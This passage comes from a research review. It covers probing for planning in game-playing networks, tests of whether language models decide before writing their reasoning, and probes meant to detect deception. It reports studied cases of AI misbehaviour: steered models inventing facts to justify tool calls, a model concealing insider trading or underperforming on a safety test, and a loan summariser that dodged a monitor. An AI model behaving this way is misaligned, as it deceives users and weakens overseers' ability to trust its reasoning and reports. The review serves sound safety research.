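3. They discarded those that made the move look clearly worse to the weak network, and those that made the position much better for the player.
4. From the rest, they chose the one that changed the weak network's probabilities the least.

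The weak network detects cues. If a change affects Leela but hardly affects the weak network, the reason it matters probably takes some calculation to find.

They patched one square at a time and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the first move. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. The gap is convincing because taking the largest of 61 effects raises the comparison average.

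A square can still matter without a plan, for example because a familiar mating pattern involves it, so Jenner and colleagues ran a second experiment that tests for planning more directly. Some of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular piece, such as a rook, could move between. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would arrive there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what the piece could do from its new square before the piece has moved there.

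They also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations, given the landing square of the first. It reached 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The difference shows that the probe didn't compute the answer entirely by itself. But a random network can't play chess, so the comparison doesn't show how well the third move could be guessed from a competent player that never looked ahead. Probes on the weak network would be a better baseline. The filtering partly addresses this problem, because the weak network gave the third move little probability even when given the position in which it has to be played.

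All these figures come from puzzles chosen to require look-ahead. In 83 per cent of them (up from 47 per cent before filtering), the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles.

### Later work on the same network

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted the seventh move's landing square better than probes on a random network did, but not accurately. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others, depending on which moves shared a landing square. Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but patching the landing squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when those squares differed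 from the player's.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, to which Leela gave about equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines. But the lines compete for the same probability, so damaging one tends to favour the other. The result is evidence that the network represents the future of both lines, but not that it compares them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

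A correct plan may also fail to determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a move from each of Leela's layers by switching off the contributions of all later layers. Using filters like Jenner and colleagues', they found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

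Leela still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles, and patching that move's landing square had an unusually large effect. In one puzzle, removing a single attention weight between the landing squares of the third and first moves cut the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead supported the right move, but not enough for Leela to play it.

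Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failure to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers, since most forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, far more than steering with random vectors did. But in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so some of the recovered solutions may owe more to a general bias toward attacking than to a suppressed plan. The location of the failure is better evidence of a suppressed plan. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, with only one feed-forward component left.

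Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the chess network Leela solved, so they couldn't have seen cases where a later layer overrode a correct plan. Such cases matter for probes on language models, because researchers usually score a probe against what the model goes on to write. If the two disagree, the probe may have detected a real plan that the model didn't carry out.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

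Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning algorithm or an explicit model of how its moves change the game. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one step to the next, and it performs three rounds of computation before each action.

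They looked for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can also take the value "never". Drawn as arrows on the grid, the decoded values often form connected routes from boxes to targets. The correct labels come from what the agent later did, and the rules of Sokoban determine whether a decoded route would work.

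A probe given only the agent's 32 activation values at one square did far better than a baseline probe given the raw contents of that square. The baseline is weak because it has no information about the rest of the board. It improved considerably when it was also given the eight neighbouring squares, so a baseline given the whole board might do better still. The activation probe hardly improved when the neighbours were added, which suggests that the agent stores each part of the route at the corresponding square.

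To test whether the agent improves its plans, Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation. With each extra round, the decoded routes generally matched its later behaviour better. That could happen in any system that settles gradually on an action. But agents of this type also solve more levels when they have extra time to compute before acting, and during training this benefit grew as the probes became more accurate. In some levels, the decoded route began as a short one that would have blocked a corridor, then changed to a longer one that worked.

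The interventions used levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the standard deviation across five sets of vectors.

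| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. Their five success rates average 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one rate is about 70 per cent or higher, so at least one random set redirected the agent in most levels. One likely reason is that the agent has only two routes, so anything that puts it off the short one will tend to send it along the long one. Another is that a random vector overlaps far more with any given direction in 32 dimensions than in the thousands a language model has. The result for boxes in layer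 3 is the most convincing because the random vectors almost never worked there.

Bush and colleagues applied the "never" vectors at every step, which kept steering the agent away from the short route. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a plan, once changed, keeps guiding behaviour by itself. A single edit at the start of the level would test that.

### Unused routes in a path-finding task

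The chess and Sokoban networks don't write text, but *Internal Planning in Language Models* trained small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on a path-finding task written as tokens. Each prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, as pairs of numbers. The model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. This path contains four nodes in the short version of the task and six in the long one. Every graph has two correct paths that share no intermediate nodes, and at least one decoy path that starts at node 1 but never reaches node 2.

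The study compresses the prompt's activations into a short code (*Z<sub>H</sub>*, one of 256 values), does the same for the model's final-layer activation at each later step, and measures how much information the two codes share. On short paths, the prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The study suggests that the model works backwards from the goal.

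It then asks whether the model also represents the correct path it doesn't write, using prompts that the model solved and the ratio

*I*(*Z<sub>H</sub>*; *Z*<sub>alt</sub>) / *I*(*Z<sub>H</sub>*; *Z*<sub>decoy</sub>)

where *Z*<sub>alt</sub> encodes the unused correct path and *Z*<sub>decoy</sub> the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the activations carry more information about the unused path.

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long |
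|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

A simple cue could produce ratios like these. In the study's graphs, node 2 is connected to only two others, the last intermediate nodes of the two correct paths. A model that encoded which numbers appear beside "2" in the prompt would have information about both correct paths and none about the decoy, without tracing either path. This would also explain why the second intermediate node stood out on short paths. Reporting the information separately for each node would help test this explanation, because on long paths the cue reveals only the last of the four intermediate nodes. The study also doesn't change any activations, so it can't show whether the model uses its information about the other path.

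The study includes a positive control for its measure. The researchers created pairs of variables whose shared information they could calculate exactly, and represented each value with real activations from a trained model. Their method ranked the pairs correctly at every code size they tried, even when each value corresponded to 16 unrelated prompts. An alternative measure based on linear prediction failed the easiest version of this test. The control shows that the method can rank statistical relationships by strength, but not that those relationships come from a plan.

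### From games to open text

These studies show that probes, patching and steering can find representations of future actions in small networks that follow fixed rules, and that changing some of those representations changes what the network does. The studies are most useful for rejecting methods. If a new technique found no sign of look-ahead in Leela on puzzles that Leela solves, we would have little reason to trust the technique's negative results on a language model.

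Success in a game is weaker evidence that a method will work on open text, because games give researchers information that open text doesn't. Jenner and colleagues knew which future move to look for and which square should hold it, and Bush and colleagues could define a plan in terms of directions on a grid. There is no list of correct continuations for an essay or a negotiation with a customer, and the model's plan, if it has one, could be at any token position and concern a topic, a tone or a hidden goal. Researchers therefore have to guess what to look for. Even in chess, where they guessed well, the effects varied greatly between types of puzzle.

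The networks also differ from ordinary language models. Leela's attention runs in both directions between squares, and the Sokoban agent carries its activations forward from step to step. The path-finding models have the same structure as ordinary language models but learned only one task.

Jenner and colleagues' use of a weak network would be easier to apply to text than their maps of the board. Researchers could make many small edits to a prompt and keep those that change a large model's later output but hardly affect a small model's predictions. This would filter out edits to the most obvious cues, but not edits to cues that only a large model can detect.

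A positive control closer to open text would be a language model that reads a description of a town and then describes a route in ordinary sentences. The town's layout would still determine which routes are correct, but the model would choose its own wording, and the researchers wouldn't know in advance which token position held the route. They could swap activations between the model's runs on two town descriptions that differ by one closed road, and check whether its opening directions change to suit the new route. If the method worked, they could gradually loosen the task, for example by allowing many acceptable routes, to find where the method fails.

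## Testing whether a decision precedes the written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, to find out why the model acted as it did. The text is much less useful if the model chose the action first and then wrote a justification. Several studies from 2026 report that probes can predict the decision from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning.

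Those activations may encode a decision, or only features of the question that make one answer likely. Suppose a user asks a model to play a song, but the model's only tool sets the volume. A probe can learn that models rarely call a tool that doesn't fit the request, so its prediction would be right even if the model decided only during the reasoning.

### Predicting tool calls

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool or reply without one. They tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call mixes requests that need a tool with requests that the model should answer directly, ask about or decline. BFCL combines simple requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that no listed tool fits. The probes had to predict what the model did, even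 when the model chose wrongly.

At the last position before the reasoning, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.90 for all four model-benchmark pairs, and above 0.95 for three of them. The scores dropped about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by its end. In over 80 per cent of cases, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end.

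Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether some of the reasoning is therefore only for show. We can't tell from the scores without a text-only baseline, because the prompts contain strong cues. Some When2Call prompts list no tools. In BFCL, requests that lead to a call come largely from different parts of the benchmark than those that don't, so a probe could succeed by recognising the source, as Devbunova's first probe did. A predictor that only checked whether a listed tool suits the request would probably do well on both benchmarks.

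The drop early in the reasoning fits either explanation. A model that had already decided wouldn't need to repeat the decision at every position, because attention can retrieve it from the end of the prompt, but features of the question could also fade from later activations. The agreement figure is more informative, because it is well above chance. About 57 per cent of When2Call requests call for a tool, so two unrelated predictors that matched this rate would agree about half the time. The measured agreement is above 80 per cent, though the reasoning could still have changed the decision in up to a fifth of cases.

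### Steering the decision

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations at the end of the prompt in runs with a tool call and subtracted the average from runs without one. They added this difference to the model's activations to encourage tool calls and subtracted it to suppress them. They tested each direction on 100 held-out requests where the model had originally done the opposite. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed at the highest steering strength.

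| Model and benchmark | Writes reasoning first | Calls suppressed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Yes | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | No | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Yes | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | No | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Yes | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Yes | 58 | 79 |

The control experiment used a direction that separates true from false in an unrelated logic task, where activations have a similar size. This is a better control than a random vector because the models do represent the difference between true and false. Steering with this direction changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction.

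The steering results don't establish that the decision came before the reasoning. The researchers computed the direction at the end of the prompt, but they added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so it could have influenced every sentence of the reasoning as well as the final choice. The results for Qwen3-4B without reasoning suggest that this matters. If steering mainly replaced a decision that was complete by the end of the prompt, it should have worked about as well when the model answered immediately. Instead, it changed fewer decisions in all four comparisons, and less than half as many on When2Call.

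Steering also seems to have worked best on requests where the model was less certain. In every combination of model, benchmark and steering direction, the requests whose outcome changed had longer reasoning on average before steering. For example, when the researchers suppressed Qwen3-4B's tool calls on When2Call, the original reasoning averaged 537 tokens for the decisions that changed and 208 for those that didn't.

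When steering changed the decision, the model often wrote reasoning that supported the new one. In one example, the user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark". Without steering, the model writes that it can only change the volume. With steering, its reasoning leads to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified cases in which steering added a tool call by Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of these they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call.

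Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalisation, and it may be. But the reasoning would look the same if the vector had biased it from the first sentence, and the bad arguments would then have helped cause the call. To separate the two explanations, researchers could steer only at the last token of the prompt. Any change in the decision would then have to start from the activations before the reasoning. They could also steer only during the reasoning, stopping before the model makes its decision.

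### Answers to yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models hadn't been trained as reasoning models, so the prompt asked them to think step by step. Each question had two options, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The researchers randomised which option was A and which was B, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

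They built each probe from the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers, measured at the colon after "Let's think step by step". The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
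| Judging sports sentences | 0.910 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6 | 78.2 |

The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. It was nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning made almost no difference, as we'd expect if the models could already answer those questions. The probe also predicted the models' mistakes. Gemma 2 2B was right on 77.2 per cent of the anachronism questions, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe that tracked only the correct answers would have scored far lower, though the wording that misled the model could still have served as a cue.

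Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes do worse where reasoning helps more. The sports task doesn't fit this well, because reasoning helped there nearly as much as in logical deduction, yet the probes worked well. The pattern is reversed within logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, with accuracy rising from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, and also had the highest AUROC, at 0.878. Its answers with and without reasoning could have agreed on at most about 76 per cent of the questions. The probe may therefore have detected features that point to the correct answer, rather than the answer the model would have given without reasoning.

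Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in cases where the model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 pairs, at most 20 per cent of answers changed. They take this as evidence that the models form the answer before the reasoning. But a model given "..." can still compute the answer from the question when it has to answer, so the test shows that the reasoning was unnecessary, not that the answer existed before it.

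In the sports task, the same replacement changed 52 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's answers, although the probe had predicted the model's answers from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.956. So activations can predict an answer that the model doesn't reliably give without its reasoning, though the unusual format might also have confused the model. When the researchers substituted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, over half the anachronism answers changed in every model, even though the probes had predicted the answers to that task almost perfectly. The activations before the reasoning therefore didn't fix the final answer.

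### Steering in a perpendicular direction

Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they steered each example in a random direction **r** with the same length as the probe's direction **w** and at right angles to it:

**r** · **w** = 0 and ‖**r**‖ = ‖**w**‖

This control estimates how many answers would change because of general damage. A model that can no longer reason about a two-option question will guess, and guessing changes about half the answers. The control's change rate did level off near 50 per cent at high strengths. A raw change rate of, say, 40 per cent would therefore mean little by itself.

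The probe's direction changed more answers than random directions did in every pair of model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions affected them less. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but a random control can't show what the probe's direction represents. A stricter control would use a direction from another yes-or-no task, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did.

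Some steered models produced a false premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true premises and then gave a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that the second pattern is evidence against the idea that steering works only by changing the reasoning, since the answer changed while the stated premises still supported the original one.

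Cox and colleagues also give the main objection to their own interpretation. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced that choice directly without altering any earlier commitment. Because the options were in random order, a fixed push towards the letter A or B can't explain the results, but a last-moment push towards the meaning "plausible" could. They therefore claim only that a direction relevant to the answer is available before the reasoning and can influence the answer. They leave open whether steering alters a mechanism by which the model commits to an answer.

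When Cox and colleagues converted the directions into token scores, the top tokens were often general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They think such a concept can reasonably be called a pre-committed answer if an observer could infer the answer from it. This standard is looser than requiring a decision, because "impossible" may describe the sentence in the question, and the model may still have to turn that description into an answer. They also tested one reasoning model, and probes predicted its answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

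### Comparing activations with the prompt's text

Mendi and Bent (2026) included the text-only baseline needed for these results in *Why2Speak*. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and asked it whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. The baseline predicted the model's decision from weighted word counts in the prompt. They chose each probe's layer using only training data.

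| Version of Qwen3-8B | When measured | AUROC from activations | AUROC from prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning first | Before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Writes reasoning first | After reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Fine-tuned to decide immediately | End of prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Activations from before the written reasoning predicted the decision only slightly better than word counts from the prompt did, and the difference was within the variation between test splits. Word counts are a weak baseline, and a better one could only make the difference smaller.

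The fine-tuned version serves as a positive control. It has to output its decision as the next token, so its activations must contain the decision, and the probe found it. This makes a faulty probe a less likely explanation for the low score before reasoning. But the control is an easy case, since a decision that the model won't output for hundreds of tokens could take a form that is harder to detect.

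Other probes were trained to identify which of five kinds of contribution the conversation needed, such as correcting a factual error or defining a term. Balanced accuracy, which weights the five kinds equally, was 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 after it, while probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. So before the reasoning, the activations contained a fair amount of information about what the conversation needed but little about whether the model would speak.

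The order of events is consistent with how the original Qwen3-8B behaved without reasoning. It spoke in 98.9 per cent of the cases where it should have stayed silent, so it had no useful immediate decision that later reasoning could justify. Cox and colleagues, by contrast, used many questions that models could already answer well without reasoning. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general claim that models decide before they reason.

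Mendi and Bent limit their result to the type of conversation they tested. The scores in the table come from short contexts reconstructed from the original scenarios. On complete conversations, the activations before reasoning held a modest signal beyond the text baseline. Mixing examples from different sources also inflated the early probes' scores, because many silent examples came from ordinary dialogue, while those that called for speech came from constructed scenarios.

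A probe's score after the reasoning needs to be compared with a baseline that is also given the reasoning text, because that text may state the decision outright. Mendi and Bent found that probe scores stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first 75 per cent of the reasoning and rose only at its end. The model could have decided late, or the probe could have detected a conclusion stated near the end of the text.

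One experiment tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by interrupting it. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 per cent of decisions, while replacing it with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Much of the effect of cutting therefore came from disrupting the usual format. But the content had some influence, since keeping the first half changed fewer decisions than using neutral text.

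### Reading activations with another language model

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, used an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into it. Jo gave Qwen3-8B a single question, in which a user wants to wash a car, says the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The model should recommend driving, since the car has to be there. In 210 runs, it recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times.

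Jo applied the oracle to 22 of these runs at a position just before the recommendation. The oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of them (68 per cent), compared with 4 of 23 cases (17 per cent) on activations from prompts about unrelated topics. Its answer was "walk" for five of the eight passages that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", so it wasn't simply repeating words from the text.

The unrelated prompts show that the oracle doesn't say "walk" regardless of its input. But they lack the cue that a short distance suggests walking, so they don't rule out that the oracle detected this cue rather than a decision. The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six runs that ended in "drive", which supports the same explanation. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides it. That could be right, but the activations in those runs didn't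 reveal the decision the model went on to make. A better control would keep the distance and the choice between walking and driving but replace the car wash with a café, where walking is sensible.

Much of the evidence also comes from after the reasoning had begun. At the start of the model's response, the oracle answered "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended in that recommendation, compared with 4 of 23 unrelated cases. This difference could easily be chance (one-sided Fisher exact test, *p* of about 0.15). Jo describes the activation results as preliminary.

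The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. Jo tested it on activations that included the model's written recommendation to walk, so the correct answer was known. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question about what the model would answer, and in 11 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive. A researcher using only the open question might have concluded that the activations contained no decision, so each wording needs its own positive control.

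### Forcing an answer partway through

Instead of looking for the decision in activations, researchers can interrupt the reasoning and ask for it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b in a small grid, where the model has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The method, called forced-action sampling, works as follows:

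1. Let the model write its full reasoning and choose a move.
2. Cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points.
3. After each cut, append a fixed phrase that requires an immediate answer.
4. Convert the scores for left, right, up and down into probabilities, and record the most likely move.
5. Find the earliest cut after which the most likely move never changes again. This is the commitment point.

If the most likely moves at six successive cuts were right, up, right, up, up and up, the model would have committed at the fourth cut. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the model's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

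Okcu and colleagues compared the point at which the forced answer settles with the point at which the text states a commitment, which they could identify in 753 decisions. The forced answer settled first in nearly all of them, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This lead may overstate how long the model had decided without saying so, because the definition of a stated commitment is strict. A concluding sentence must name the final move, and no later sentence can name a different one. If the model favours "up", then briefly reconsiders "left" near the end, the stated commitment moves to the end.

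The text often contains an earlier hint of the decision, because in most cases the model named a possible move before its forced answer settled. The first mention of a candidate move came at a median of 30 per cent of the way through the text, and only 37 per cent of decisions had reached their commitment point before that mention.

When a model's default answer happens to be its final choice, this method can also record an early commitment that the model never had to form. When forced to answer without any reasoning, the model favoured moving right. In decisions that ended in "right", that move started with an average probability of 0.66, while "up" and "down" each started at 0.14 in decisions that ended in those moves. Decisions to move right also had the earliest median commitment point, 0.39, and decisions to move down had the latest, 0.61.

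We can identify the commitment point only in hindsight. The most likely move changed six times on average before settling, and even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the most likely move still had an 8.9 per cent chance of changing again. If we require the probability to stay above 0.8 for the rest of the reasoning, the median commitment point moves from 0.49 to 0.65.

### Whether forcing measures a decision or creates one

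A model that must choose among four moves will always pick one, just as Jo's oracle named an option even for unrelated text. The phrase used to force an answer also becomes part of the input, and the model can do new computation while processing it. The forced answer therefore shows what the model would choose if interrupted at that point, but not that it had already made that choice before the interruption.

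Two of Okcu and colleagues' results are reasons to take the forced answers seriously. At the last cut, the forced answer always matched the real move. The probability of the eventual move also rose almost as described above when the researchers kept only cuts from before the model first mentioned a candidate move, so the model wasn't merely repeating a move it had named.

However, the answer may follow from the written reasoning without any hidden decision. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. When forced to answer, gpt-oss-20b gave the move associated with the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move associated with the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. So part of the reasoning is enough to favour a move. If a different language model could predict the move equally well from the same unfinished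 reasoning, the forced answers would reveal little beyond what a careful reader could infer.

An apparent commitment is also easy to overturn. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the second most likely move was correct. The forced answer switched to that move in every case where the eventual move's probability was below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the answer in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

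Changing activations had much less effect. A readout of the last 12 reasoning tokens predicted how decisive the forced answer would be, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline using the length of the reasoning. But steering towards a particular move succeeded only 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as a random direction of the same length. Replacing all the activations at those 12 tokens with ones from another run produced the other run's move in 20.8 per cent of cases. The researchers caution that no steering direction is known to work for this model, so steering may have failed because of the method.

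Another test would restart the model from each point where its reasoning was cut and let it finish normally many times, without forcing an answer. If the model had already committed to a move by that point, nearly all the continuations should end in the same move. Comparing their final moves with the forced answers would show whether the remaining reasoning still changes the outcome. Even complete agreement could occur just because one move is obvious, so the comparison would be most useful in positions where two moves are equally good.

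### Asking a model what it intended

A model could also report whether it had meant to write something. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) points out that conversation alone can't distinguish a genuine report about an internal state from an invented one. Lindsey therefore injected representations of known concepts into models' activations and examined how the models' reports changed.

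*Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* describes a test of prior intention. The researchers put an unnatural word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model says the word was an accident. The researchers then repeat the conversation but inject a vector for "bread" into the model's activations before the reply, and the model accepts the word as intentional. A LessWrong post of the same title reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this pattern most strongly, and some other models did to a lesser degree.

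The text before the model's explanation is the same in both cases, so the change in its answer must come from the altered activations. The post concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it was responsible for the word. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary explanation, which a model could base entirely on the text.

The injected vector activates the concept of bread, but that isn't necessarily an intention to write the word. The model may then accept the word because it seems to fit the conversation. Mentioning a bakery earlier in the prompt might have the same effect, in which case the model's answer would depend on whether the word was relevant rather than whether the model had intended to write it.

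Two comparisons are especially important here. The first injects an unrelated concept, such as "umbrella". The model should still disown "bread"; if it doesn't, the injection may simply be making it more agreeable. The second injects "bread" without putting the word in the reply, which tests whether the vector alone makes the model write it. If the same injection strength both produces the word and leads the model to claim it as its own, the claim is more plausibly connected to a state that can cause the output.

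Researchers could apply the same design to tool calls. They would insert a call that the model wouldn't normally make, inject the tool-call direction only before the reasoning, and ask the model whether it had intended the call. Repeating this with a direction for a different tool would show whether the model's answer depends on the particular call or only on a general tendency to use tools.

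## Testing whether a deception probe reads intent or wording

A model that intends to deceive people could also lie when they ask what it intended, so researchers have trained probes to detect deception from a model's activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Such an intention is a plan, because the model would have to choose its words for the belief they will produce. To train a probe to detect this intention, researchers need examples of models that clearly have it and models that clearly don't. Smith and colleagues argue that these examples don't yet exist. Current probes learn from substitutes, such as an instruction to lie, a fictional role or a false statement.

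### Training on an instruction to lie

Later studies often use a design by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, as their baseline. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Take a true fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply to two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person.
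3. Record the activations at each token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell from these activations which prompt came before the reply.

To score a new response, researchers average the probe's output over the response's tokens. They flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the probe flags 1 per cent of answers to everyday requests.

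The probe can't learn whether the statement is true, because leaving out the last five tokens cuts the statement off before the word "largest". It can't use the subject of the fact to tell the prompts apart either, because the same fact follows both. It can learn only from the instruction and whatever the model computed from it. The probe could be detecting an intention to deceive, or it could be detecting a trace of the word "deceptive" that attention carried forward, as with the sound of "fright" at the line break in a couplet. The model doesn't deceive anyone in these examples, because the researchers supply the reply and the reply is true.

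The instruction-pair probe nevertheless reached an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. Those scenarios differ greatly from the training data, so the probe had learned more than the presence of one word. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues also reported that the probe sometimes flagged honest responses. They acknowledge, as Gupta and colleagues point out, that such probes can detect topics related to deception rather than deception itself.

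One of the original paper's headline results was that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which needs no threshold.

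### Why the labels are uncertain

Smith and colleagues distinguish a conditioned response from deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks its target believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They also discuss a harder case, in which a model learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some applicants.

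Role-play is also ambiguous. When a model plays a conspiracy theorist and says the Moon landing was a hoax, it could be lying or writing fiction as instructed. Smith and colleagues also found prompts that seem to change what the model treats as true. If they do, a false statement the model makes under such a prompt would be sincere.

They recommend counterfactual prompts that change the model's beliefs about its situation. They compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, it has probably learned a routine and isn't trying to mislead anyone. The equivalent test for a language model would be to tell it that the user already knows the truth. A false statement can't mislead that user, so a model that lies strategically should have less reason to make one.

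### True and false answers under the same persona

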